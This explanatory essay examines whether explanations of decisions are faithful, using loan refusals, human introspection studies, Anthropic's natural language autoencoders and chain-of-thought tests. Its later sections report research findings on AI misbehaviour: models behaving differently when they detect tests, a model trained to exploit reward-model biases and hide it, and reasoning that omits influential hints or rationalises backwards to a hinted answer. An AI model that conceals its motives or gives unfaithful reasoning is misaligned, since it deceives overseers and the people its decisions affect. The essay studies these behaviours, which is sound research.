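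There are usually many such changes. In the logistic regression at the start of the loan example, two fewer late payments would have lowered the applicant's score from 31 to 14 per cent, an address elsewhere would have lowered it to 15 per cent, and an extra £15,000 of income to 19.8 per cent, just below the bank's limit of 20. The bank could truthfully tell her any of these, but the change in a counterfactual need not involve anything that counted against her. The extra income, for example, would be an odd answer to why the bank refused her, because every pound she earned lowered her score.

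Lenders are supposed to report the smallest change, but "smallest" has no fixed meaning when one change is in pounds and another is a house move. In an example from Hinns and colleagues, a lender refuses a woman of 30 who has a temporary contract and earns €25,000. The model would have accepted her if she had been a man earning €28,000. It would also have accepted her if she had been 31, with a permanent contract and €26,000. The first change alters two features and the second alters three, so a lender that counts altered features should report the first, which mentions gender. If the lender instead puts every feature on a scale from 0 to 1 and measures distance, the first change has a length of √(0.3² + 1²) ≈ 1.04 and the second has a length of √(0.1² + 1² + 0.2²) ≈ 1.02, so it should report the second. A lender that looks at both explanations before it announces a measure can therefore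 choose distance and avoid telling the woman that her gender mattered.

Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if it does not come first under the ranking the lender was actually committed to. They find that an outside auditor usually can't detect this, even with full access to the procedure. Many search methods don't examine every possible change, so a different random seed can produce a different explanation. This variation often affects the usual measures of quality more than cherry-picking does. The researchers therefore recommend standard, reproducible procedures over attempts to catch cherry-picking afterwards.

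A bank could publish a cryptographic commitment to its ranking rule and random seed, just as it can for its model. This would stop it from choosing a rule after seeing the explanations, but it could still choose in advance a rule that never mentions gender. An auditor with access to the model can test it more directly by changing the recorded gender on every refused application and counting how many decisions change. This test will miss a model that infers gender from other entries, but it doesn't depend on which explanations the bank chooses to give.

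### When tests of faithfulness disagree

American lenders who refuse credit must by law state the "principal reasons", and the official interpretation of the rule requires these to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". In effect, the law requires a faithful explanation. But researchers measure faithfulness in several ways, and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that three existing measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

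Two of the three measures are simple. Comprehensiveness is how far the score falls when the tester removes the features the explanation names. Sufficiency is how much of the score remains when she keeps only those features. One might expect the features that matter most to do well on these two measures. The third, infidelity, tests how well the numbers in an explanation such as LIME's predict the effect of many small changes.

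An example from Shanklin and colleagues shows why the more comprehensive of two explanations may not be the more sufficient. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's log-odds of default (z in the logistic formula), but neither adds anything alone. A past delinquency adds 3 and a run of recent credit inquiries adds 2.5, whatever else is in the record. The lender's letter has room for two reasons. One draft names the short history and the delinquency, and another names the delinquency and the inquiries. The first is more comprehensive, because removing its features lowers the log-odds by 7, compared with 5.5 for the second. But the second is more sufficient. Keeping only its features preserves 5.5, while keeping only those in the first preserves 3, because a short history adds nothing without heavy credit use.

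Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure that would lead to the second draft. It starts from an approved applicant's record, switches the features one at a time to the refused applicant's values, and averages each feature's effect over every possible order of switching. The short history and the heavy credit use then get 2 each, and the letter leaves both out. Shanklin and colleagues object that the letter would give the applicant no reason to check the credit-use figure for a clerical error, although correcting that figure alone would lower her log-odds by 4, more than correcting either feature the letter mentions.

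They conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement until someone specifies what the explanation asserts. A letter might assert that certain facts were enough for a refusal, or that the applicant would have done better without them. The purpose of the letter should decide which. This seems right, and it means that a lender that calls its explanations faithful should name the test it used, or the claim tells us little. Still, if the length of her employment had no effect on the score, a letter that gave it as a reason for the refusal would fail either test.

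### Rudin's case for models that need no explanation

Cynthia Rudin thinks that lenders and courts should avoid these difficulties by not using opaque models for such decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that an explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that gave the same answer as the model in every case could do the model's job, and if people could also understand it, the bank could use it instead of the network. So if the bank needs the network, any explanation that people can follow must differ from it for some applicants. A simple model that agrees with the network 90 per cent of the time is wrong about the network's decision for one applicant in ten, and an applicant can't tell whether her own case is one of those.

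Even if a simple model matches all of the original model's answers, it may not be faithful to it, because two models can reach the same answers from different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, the program that scored Eric Loomis. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores and concluded that race affected the scores. Rudin replies that the scores may depend on age in a way the journalists' model couldn't represent, and race could then seem to matter only because it was correlated with age in the data. Outsiders can't settle the question by inspecting the formula, because it is secret.

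Her argument is about explanations of a whole model, and it rules out a simple account that is right about everybody. It does not rule out a counterfactual such as "With no late payments, the network would have scored you at 12 per cent", which is much simpler than the network and entirely true. A counterfactual can be both because it describes so little of the model, which also leaves the bank free to pick a convenient one.

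Rudin's alternative is to build models that people can follow from the start. One program she helped to develop produced a short list of rules for predicting whether a defendant would be arrested again within two years. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. They were about as accurate as COMPAS on records from Florida. A defendant can apply them to himself in a few seconds. He can also see that they count being young and male against a defendant, which is a doubtful ground for keeping anyone in jail, and object to it.

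Whether such models are less accurate than opaque ones depends on the data. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning methods on twenty sets of tabular data, the kind a bank keeps. An additive model uses a separate curve for each fact and adds up the results, so a clerk can read off what each fact contributed. After 68,500 runs, they found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. But Hollmann and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, trained a large neural network on millions of artificial tables that beat the leading earlier methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows. An opaque model may therefore be more accurate on some tables, and a lender should measure the difference on its own records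 before accepting the opacity, since one percentage point of accuracy on 100,000 applications is 1,000 decisions.

Rudin's advice doesn't help with language models, because nobody has built a model that people can follow and that handles text nearly as well. If the bank wants software that reads the applicant's letters and bank statements, it will have to use an opaque model.

### Turning activations into text

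A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each word or part of a word. These contain information about how the model is handling the text, some of which may never appear in its answer. An older tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks an activation into components from a learned dictionary, and people then have to work out what each component stands for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a natural language autoencoder as replacing the dictionary with ordinary English.

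*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) presents a method for describing a language model's activations in words. The researchers keep the model's weights fixed and record its activation h at one layer, typically about two-thirds of the way through. They feed h to a modified copy of the model, the verbaliser, in the place where a word would normally go, and the verbaliser writes a description. Another copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activation. The error is the squared distance between h and ĥ. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a small error, and at the same time adjusts the reconstructor to reduce it.

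They report the match as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean and the average squared error is 0.15, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0.7. Always guessing the mean would give 0, and perfect reconstruction would give 1. Anthropic's autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

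An untrained verbaliser wrote nonsense, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries by another Claude model, which was told to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" as it read a passage. This training alone brought the FVE to 0.3 or 0.4, but it also means that the descriptions began as one model's guesses about what goes on inside another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

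The best-known results concern whether a model recognises that it is being tested, which it may do without writing so. Developers want to know whether it behaves the same outside tests. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of such awareness on 26 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems, compared with less than 1 per cent of real conversations from users who had agreed to the use of their data. The researchers took descriptions at 50 random points in each transcript and counted the transcript if a grading model found awareness of a test in any of them. If one description in 200 wrongly mentioned a test, about 22 per cent of transcripts would be counted by mistake. The low figure for real conversations shows that errors are generally rarer than this, but they could be more common on programming problems that look like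 test questions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the percentages to compare conditions, not to estimate how often the model believes it is in a test.

They also tried to change the measurement deliberately. Pushing the model's activations in a direction associated with being tested increased the signs of awareness, and pushing the other way reduced them. Rewriting the test questions to look more realistic reduced the signs or left them unchanged on all eleven tests, although some of the differences were small enough to be chance. So the descriptions respond to something relevant inside the model.

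Another experiment tested whether an AI agent could discover the hidden motive behind a model's odd behaviour without access to its training data. The researchers trained a small Claude model on documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases of the reward models that developers use to grade chatbots. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal this. The agent succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of audits with the autoencoder and in under 3 per cent without it, even with other interpretability tools. The choice of layer also matters, because an autoencoder trained on a later layer described individual biases but not the motive that connected them.

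Researchers have since tried the method on models that hint at a secret word but never say it. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that describing the difference between such a model's activations and those of the original model revealed the word in most cases. Researchers also used the method to detect emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave widely. It did better than a method that looks only at outputs, but worse than the best existing methods.

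### Why a good reconstruction can contain false claims

Some details in the verbaliser's descriptions are invented. When asked to describe an activation from a couplet about a man and a carrot, it quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. For a passage about Korean historical records, it named a source that the passage didn't mention. Such mistakes are easy to catch by comparing the description with the original text, but a statement about what the model suspects or intends can't be checked this way.

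The reconstruction score can't remove these errors, because it applies to the description as a whole. A description that names the wrong Korean source still conveys that the passage is about Korean history, which brings the reconstructor's estimate closer to the right activation, so the false detail can survive. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions, removing true ones usually damaged the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the pattern was too noisy to show which claims in a given description were true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly level throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved. The researchers put more trust in broad themes and in claims that recur at several neighbouring words.

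The two copies could also develop a private code. If the verbaliser always wrote "rabbit" for activations of a certain kind and the reconstructor learned to map that word back to them, the score would be excellent even if the text had nothing to do with rabbits. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, reordered them and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so they seem to depend mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

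A description may also score well by repeating the input. The model computed the activation from the text, so someone who knows the text can rebuild much of the activation. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls this the usual objection to methods that describe activations in words. Anthropic's descriptions sometimes quote the input, but they are too short to copy all of it.

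A harder problem is that the verbaliser, itself a capable language model, can draw its own conclusions. Suppose an activation encodes only that the text is a bug report in a certain format. The verbaliser may recognise the format from SWE-bench and write that the model knows it is being tested, even though the model had not made that connection. In the hidden-motive experiment, the verbaliser started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it already had the fictitious study in its weights. This hardly matters to an auditor, who wants to expose the motive by any means, but it makes the result weaker evidence that the motive was present in the activation she was reading.

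Finally, an activation may contain information that the model never uses, so a description could be accurate about the activation and still not give a reason the model acted on. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) argues that how much the reconstruction changes when someone reverses a claim differs in practice from how sensitive the model is to that change. Researchers can test whether the model uses the information by changing the activation. In one experiment, Claude was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, computed how this altered the reconstructed activation, and added the difference to the real one. This changed the rhyme to "mouse" or "house", but only about half the time. Such an intervention gives much better evidence about reasons than a high score does, but each claim requires a separate experiment.

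### What Anthropic uses these tools for

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to explain the mechanisms of neural networks completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the team was prioritizing work that could improve safety within about 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) as a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Researchers have found it hard to explain a model's mechanisms completely but feasible to translate its activations into text, and Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on tools that do this.

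According to Lindsey, these descriptions are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. But they are increasingly needed, because newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for people to inspect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the descriptions mainly to suggest hypotheses. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered some English questions in Russian, the descriptions kept referring to a Russian-speaking user well before any Russian appeared. The researchers suspected faulty training examples, searched for them, and found foreign-language questions that had been translated into English but paired with untranslated answers.

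## How well people know the reasons for their own decisions

If a bank's staff took loan decisions back from its model, an applicant could ask the loan officer why he had refused her. Reading his reasons from his brain would be no easier than reading a network's reasons from its weights, but he could give an answer. Psychologists have argued for half a century about how often such answers match the real reasons.

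### The stocking study

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a supposed consumer survey in which 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. When interviewers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position. When they asked directly whether position could have had an effect, nearly everyone denied it. The researchers guessed that shoppers pass over the first things they see in case something better comes later.

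In another experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", and then named a detergent. Learning the pairs made them more likely to answer "Tide". Across eight such cues, the share of expected answers doubled from 10 to 20 per cent. The students could still recall the word pairs, but explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

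Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by judging what would plausibly lead someone to make it, rather than by remembering how they made it. They base this judgement on theories of behaviour that they share with the people around them. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the guests may only have considered why people generally enjoy parties, and then checked that his worst enemies hadn't been there. On this account, his answer is sometimes right, but only when the plausible cause is also the real one.

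If that is so, an outsider who knows only the outline of the situation should explain the choice just as well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read a long file on someone applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. They varied five facts: whether the file said the applicant was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated her on four qualities and said how each fact had affected each rating. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such facts would affect them.

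The researchers correlated these answers with the true effects, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match. For ratings of intelligence, the readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects, and the outsiders' guesses 0.98. For likeability, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the outsiders did about as badly. The two groups largely agreed on all four qualities, even where both were wrong.

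### Reasons for choices that people never made

Unlike the shoppers in the stocking study, the participants in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) were asked to explain choices they had not made. An experimenter held up photographs of two women's faces, and the participant pointed to the more attractive one. In some rounds the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph, then asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants objected at once to only about 13 per cent of the swaps. The figure was no more than 26 per cent even after including cases where they said later that they had noticed something. In most of the other cases, they gave reasons for preferring a face they had just turned down. The researchers called this choice blindness.

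They then compared these reasons with the ones people gave for faces they had actually chosen. Independent raters found them no less specific, emotional or certain. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, repeated the comparison on a new set of 391 explanations, using word counts and a statistical method that maps texts by meaning, and again found very few differences. One participant praised a rejected face by saying "I like big eyes". If people normally explained a choice by remembering how they had made it, the two kinds of explanation should have differed. The similarity suggests that in both cases people mostly described whatever was attractive in the photograph in front of them.

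Neurologists had already seen something more extreme in split-brain patients, whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to control epilepsy. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient a chicken's claw on the side visible to his left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, and a snowy scene on the side visible to his right. When they asked him to point to related pictures, he pointed to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. Asked about the shovel, he said you need one to clean out the chicken shed. Making up an explanation like this without meaning to deceive is called confabulation. His case shows that a person can confabulate fluently with no access to the real cause of a choice. But the surgery had removed access that other people have, so the case is poor evidence of how often they confabulate.

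### Problems with the early studies

The stocking study is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that something else may have influenced any given person more. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues more generally that Nisbett and Wilson's results may reflect what participants thought the experimenters wanted. Asking which pair is best implies that the pairs differ, and position is a poor reason for calling one the best.

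*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects on philosophical grounds that researchers have confused the process of deciding with its causes. It argues that people could introspect only the process, and that researchers have also treated reasoning about a past decision as if it were introspection. A shopper may have held each pair of stockings, felt that the last was softer and chosen it for that reason. If its position made it feel softer, she was wrong about the stockings and unaware of a cause, but her account of how she decided was accurate.

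This is a good defence of introspection, but it is little help to people who have to rely on the reasons they are given. Suppose a loan officer refuses an applicant because she seems unreliable, and she seems unreliable to him because of her accent. He may describe his deliberation perfectly and still not mention the effect of her accent, which is what she most needs to know.

Nisbett and Bellows's study of the job applicant has a statistical flaw because it compared average reports with average effects. Suppose the spilled coffee made half the readers like the applicant more and the other half like her less by the same amount. The average effect would be zero, and if every reader described her own reaction correctly, the average report would be zero too. The averages would not show that every reader had been right. Smith and Miller therefore reanalysed the data person by person in 1978 and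 found evidence that the readers had some access to their reasons. MacCoun (1983), in *In Search of Introspection*, explains that readers who said a fact had influenced them tended to give above-average ratings. The correlations were small, though, and a reader could have inferred from her own high rating that something in the file must have impressed her.

The original correlations were also very imprecise, because each rested on only five facts. If those five are treated as a sample of all the facts the experimenters might have varied, a correlation of 0.14 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.91, so the low correlations can't establish that the readers lacked insight.

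Later studies examined many cases for each participant to estimate what influenced that particular person, but their results conflicted. MacCoun describes a study by Wright and Rip in which high-school students and their parents ranked 32 imaginary colleges, and described their own preferences more accurately than their relatives could. But in a study by Weiss and Brown, women recorded their moods for two months, along with the weather, the day of the week and other possible influences. Their beliefs about what had affected their moods differed greatly from what the records implied, and were almost identical to outsiders' guesses. One likely reason is that people rank colleges by considering facts on a page, but don't choose their moods by considering what might influence them.

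### Did people really miss the swaps?

Someone who notices that an experimenter has handed over the wrong photograph may be too polite to say so. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the original experiment had ruled this out. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested the possibility more directly in two experiments with 64 people. They used a computer instead of a card trick and measured participants' pupils, which widen when people are surprised.

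In the first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs. In 8 of 30 rounds, the computer then displayed the rejected picture for five seconds and asked them to explain their choice. They pointed out 56 per cent of the swaps. Afterwards the researchers revealed the trick, gave them a sheet with all the pairs and asked which ones had been swapped. The participants picked out 83 per cent of the swaps they had not mentioned, and on average wrongly marked fewer than one pair each. Of the ten people who had mentioned no swaps, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for the picture on the screen.

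The second experiment used black-and-white faces, as Johansson's had, and the results were less striking. Its 23 participants later identified only 29 per cent of the swaps they had not reported at the time. But strangers' faces are hard to remember, and the participants also failed to identify almost half of the swaps they had pointed out aloud. If the swaps they noticed silently were equally memorable, then after allowing for wrong guesses, they had probably noticed a little under half of the unreported swaps and missed the rest.

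In both experiments people's pupils widened more for swapped pictures than for the ones they had chosen, even when they said nothing at the time. The result is less certain for swaps that they neither mentioned nor identified later, because the widening was significant only in the second experiment. The first had just 16 usable trials of this kind, from 11 people. A wide pupil also doesn't prove that someone was aware of the swap. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) ran an online survey before an Argentine election and moved some of people's answers to the opposite side of the scale. People left 55 per cent of the altered answers uncorrected, but were less confident in them than in their real answers. The researchers interpreted this as unconscious detection.

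Grassi and colleagues give reason to doubt that most people in such experiments don't know what they chose, although participants may have trusted the computer less than they would a skilled card trick. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) offers some opposing evidence. Participants confidently rejected outcomes they had wanted if they had reached them through a wrong movement, so people's sense of what they chose depends partly on cues such as their own actions.

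Stated reasons are no more faithful when people notice the wrong picture but don't mention it. Eight people said they had gone along with the wrong picture and explained it anyway. An explanation for a picture someone didn't choose has no connection with their actual choice, whether or not they noticed the error. Listeners face the same difficulty as before, because such explanations sound like any others.

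### Comparing reported weights with actual choices

All these experiments were designed to expose people's mistakes. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, instead measured how well people could describe how they made ordinary choices, in five studies with 1,144 Americans. Participants made 100 choices about which of two homes they would rent, using a table of nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Another group chose between real films and had to watch the trailer of one they had picked. The researchers told people beforehand to pay attention to how they were choosing, but didn't tell them they would have to describe it.

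To find out what had actually influenced each person, the researchers fitted models to the 100 choices. The fullest model gives each home a value

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

where each x is the home's score on one attribute and each w is how much the person cares about it. This is the same kind of weighted sum as the bank's simple model, except that here the weights describe a human being. A program searches for the weights that best predict which home the person chose each time. Many people take short cuts, so the researchers also fitted models in which someone looks at a single attribute, counts several attributes equally, or considers only which home is better on each attribute and not by how much. Only about 40 per cent of people were best described by the full weighted sum. Earlier studies had assumed that everyone used it, and so may have marked accurate reports as wrong. To check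 the fitting, the researchers ran it on simulated choosers whose weights they knew, and it recovered them.

After the last choice, people rated how much each attribute had mattered on a 100-point scale. For each person, the researchers calculated the correlation between the nine reported weights and the nine fitted ones. The correlation would be 1 even if someone reported half the true value of every weight, so the researchers also measured the gap between the reported and fitted weights directly. On a scale from −1 to 1, this gap averaged 0.12 or 0.13 for homes and 0.21 for films.

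A high correlation doesn't prove that people used introspection. They could have noticed that they kept choosing the bigger home and concluded that size mattered to them, much as an outsider would. The researchers therefore paired each new participant with an earlier chooser, showed them all 100 of that person's choices and paid them according to how accurately they worked out that chooser's weights. These observers saw the same choices and had, on average, the same general knowledge of how people pick homes. If the choosers had nothing more to go on, the observers should have done equally well.

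| Choices | Choosers' average correlation | Observers' average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Homes, same set for everyone | 0.80 | about 0.63 |
| Homes, new set for each person | 0.86 | not tested |
| Films | 0.57 | about 0.32 |

Choosers did better than observers in both comparisons, even though only the observers were paid for accuracy. But the observers scored high enough to suggest that the choosers could have inferred much of what they knew. Researchers have since run a similar test on language models.

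About half of those choosing homes relied on a single attribute, so they needed only to name it to get a perfect score. Without people who relied on a single attribute, the averages for homes fall only slightly, to 0.75 and 0.82, and the average for films falls to 0.52. People were worse at describing their method. Between 35 and 47 per cent correctly said which short cuts they had and had not used, compared with about 17 per cent by chance. Individuals ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and questionnaires about how much insight people think they have did not predict who would do well.

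The results surprised specialists. The researchers described the task with homes to 147 people working in decision science, who on average predicted a correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted more.

It is still unclear whether the choosers' advantage came from introspection. A woman who has always hated small flats could report that she gave size a lot of weight without having observed how she made her last 100 decisions. Morris and colleagues think it unlikely that such prior knowledge explains the whole advantage, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the chooser in traits such as age and race. But they concede that they have not ruled it out. In 1977 Nisbett and Wilson suggested controlling for this by asking people for their weights before they saw any of the cases,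 but the 2025 studies asked only afterwards. It hardly matters to a loan applicant whether an officer relies on introspection or prior knowledge, because an officer who already knows that he cares most about debts can still give her an accurate answer.

### When a person's reasons can be believed

The old and new findings conflict less than they seem to. Nisbett and Wilson predicted that people would report their reasons accurately when the real influences were noticeable and plausible and few other plausible causes competed with them. A table of nine labelled attributes meets the first two conditions very well, whereas position on a counter is easy to notice but seems an absurd reason for preferring one stocking to another. The 2025 results are evidence against the further claim that people know no more about their choices than an informed outsider could work out.

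A loan officer who compares written applications is in much the same position as someone choosing homes. If he says he gives late payments more weight than income, he is probably right, especially if the bank trained him to do so. Nisbett and Wilson expected people such as university admissions officers, who learn explicit rules and are regularly told whether they are following them, to report their reasons accurately.

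He is much less likely to know about influences that nobody would list. These include the order in which he read the files, the contrast with a hopeless application just before, the applicant's posture and tone of voice, and things that did not happen, such as a smile. A month later he may also have forgotten what was in the file, and will tend to supply whatever reason usually justifies a refusal. Careful attention may not help much. MacCoun asked some people to think aloud while judging others, and some to attend closely to the task, but neither group described its reasons significantly better than people without special instructions.

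People are also less reliable about close decisions, and the officer's confidence may not reveal a mistake. Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider (2021), in *People confabulate with high confidence*, used brain recordings from 30 people to estimate which of two overlapping images each person had chosen to attend to, and sometimes told them it was the other one. People who accepted the false feedback were more confident than those who correctly resisted it, and this happened most when the recorded signal was weak and variable. But the decoding was right only 78 per cent of the time in tests, so some of the supposedly false feedback must have been true, particularly when the signal was weak. That alone could produce part of the pattern.

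People may also have a motive not to know their reasons or not to tell them. People choosing between imaginary homes have nothing to hide, but a loan officer who marks applicants down for their race has a motive to believe, and to say, that he did it because of their debts. Morris and colleagues name social bias as a case in which their results might not hold. To find out whether race influences an officer, the bank would have to compare his decisions on files that differ only in the applicant's race, as an auditor would do to test the model.

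## What language models say about their own decisions

Suppose the bank uses a language model to decide on loan applications after reading each applicant's letters and bank statements. The model can explain a refusal in two ways. Before deciding, it may write out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought, which might go through the applicant's income, debts and late payments and conclude that the loan is too risky. It may also write an explanation afterwards, when the applicant asks why.

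A chain of thought can affect a language model's decision. The model writes one word or part of a word at a time and computes each from all the text so far, so its written reasoning becomes part of the input to its answer. An account written afterwards cannot affect the decision, but it may still contain information about it, because within one conversation the model can use both the earlier words and the activations it computed at them.

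Neither a chain of thought nor a later explanation has to be faithful, because ordinary training doesn't reward faithfulness. Developers first train a model to predict text written by people, including many explanations of how they add numbers or choose a flat. They then reward the model for correct answers and for responses that readers rate highly. Nobody compares its explanations with its activations, so the model can be rewarded for a chain of thought that ends in the right answer or a later explanation that readers find convincing.

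### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

The usual test of a chain of thought works like the stocking study. Researchers introduce a known influence and see whether the explanation mentions it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts in which the right option was always in the same position. The models often chose that position for a new question too and argued in detail for the option there, but never mentioned the pattern. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that such biases reduced accuracy by as much as 36 per cent.

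Yanda Chen and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 on reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. They planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where the hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than the ones that mentioned it.

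In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a larger version on 12 models with downloadable weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each of six hints pointing to a wrong option. The five hints given in words made a model switch to the wrong option in 10,276 runs. Young then used a Claude model to classify whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. As a second measure, Young applied keyword rules and used a panel of three other models to decide the unclear cases.

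| What the hint said | Runs in which the answer switched | Acknowledged, by the Claude judge | Acknowledged, by the second measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's data tags list it as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
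| It comes from an answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

With Claude as the judge, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of cases overall, ranging from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The increase since the 2025 study may not reflect progress, because DeepSeek-R1, which both studies tested, scored 39 per cent in that study and 74.8 per cent in this one. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

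Whether a chain of thought counts as acknowledging the professor's hint depends on the definition. One that mentions the professor's opinion and then gives scientific reasons for the same option satisfies a keyword rule, but it doesn't meet the Claude judge's criterion, which was an acknowledgment that the opinion determined the answer.

The lowest figure in the table is probably too low. Young's sixth hint moved the wrong option to the top of the list, and models switched to that option in only 186 of about 6,000 runs. Any small change to a prompt can change the answer when the choice is close, so perhaps that many switches would have happened whatever the hint. If 186 of the 650 switches in the first row were not caused by the hint, the models acknowledged it in about 50 per cent of the rest. The same correction raises the figure in the last row only to 84 per cent, so a large difference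 between the hints remains.

Most users see the answer but not the reasoning behind it. In a keyword search, Young found the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) sorts 10,506 such cases. In 55.4 per cent of them, the hint appears in the reasoning but not in the answer, and in 11.8 per cent it appears in neither. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but it may just be brevity, since the prompt asked the model to select one option and a short answer omits most of the reasoning. Either way, a loan applicant who received only the answer would usually not find out what had influenced it.

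### Whether an omission makes the reasoning false

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test confuses an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. Any short text about a network's computation must leave things out. They propose asking whether the written reasoning contributed to the answer. To test this, they replace all of the reasoning with three dots and see whether the answer changes. When they ran the hint test on three small models, the models failed to mention the hint at least 80 per cent of the time. In many settings, more than 20 per cent of the chains of thought that failed the hint test passed the dots test, and in one setting 60 per cent did.

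They also generated 128 chains of thought for each question and estimated the chance that at least one in a batch of a given size would mention the hint. For the professor's hint, one model's chance was close to 90 per cent with batches of 16. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that such a model often leaves the hint out for lack of space rather than because its reasoning has nothing to do with the hint. But if a model mentions the hint in a fraction p of its chains of thought, the chance of at least one mention in 16 is

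1 − (1 − p)¹⁶

which is already 89 per cent when p is 13 per cent. Someone who reads a single chain of thought would still usually miss the hint. For hints in data tags, larger batches made little difference.

Their objection is right about some omissions, such as leaving the address out of a refusal letter that lists the late payments. Leaving out a hint that changed the answer is harder to excuse, because without the hint the model would have decided differently.

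An answer can also depend on written reasoning without that reasoning being honest. In a case that Barez and colleagues describe, Claude received a trigonometry problem whose last step was to multiply by 5, along with a hint that the answer was 4. Researchers traced the model's activations and found that it had worked backwards from the hint, divided 4 by 5 and written down 0.8 as if it had calculated the cosine. The written reasoning was a rationalisation, but it could still pass the test with the dots because the answer may well have depended on the 0.8.

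### When a model can't do without its written reasoning

A chain of thought is most trustworthy when the task is too long for the model to do without writing. A language model has a fixed number of layers, and in the usual design information passes only upwards through them. A calculation with more successive steps than the layers can perform has to go through the text, because the model can only bring a result from the top layer back to the bottom by writing a word. If a model needs its written partial results to multiply two very long numbers, changing one of those results should change the final answer.

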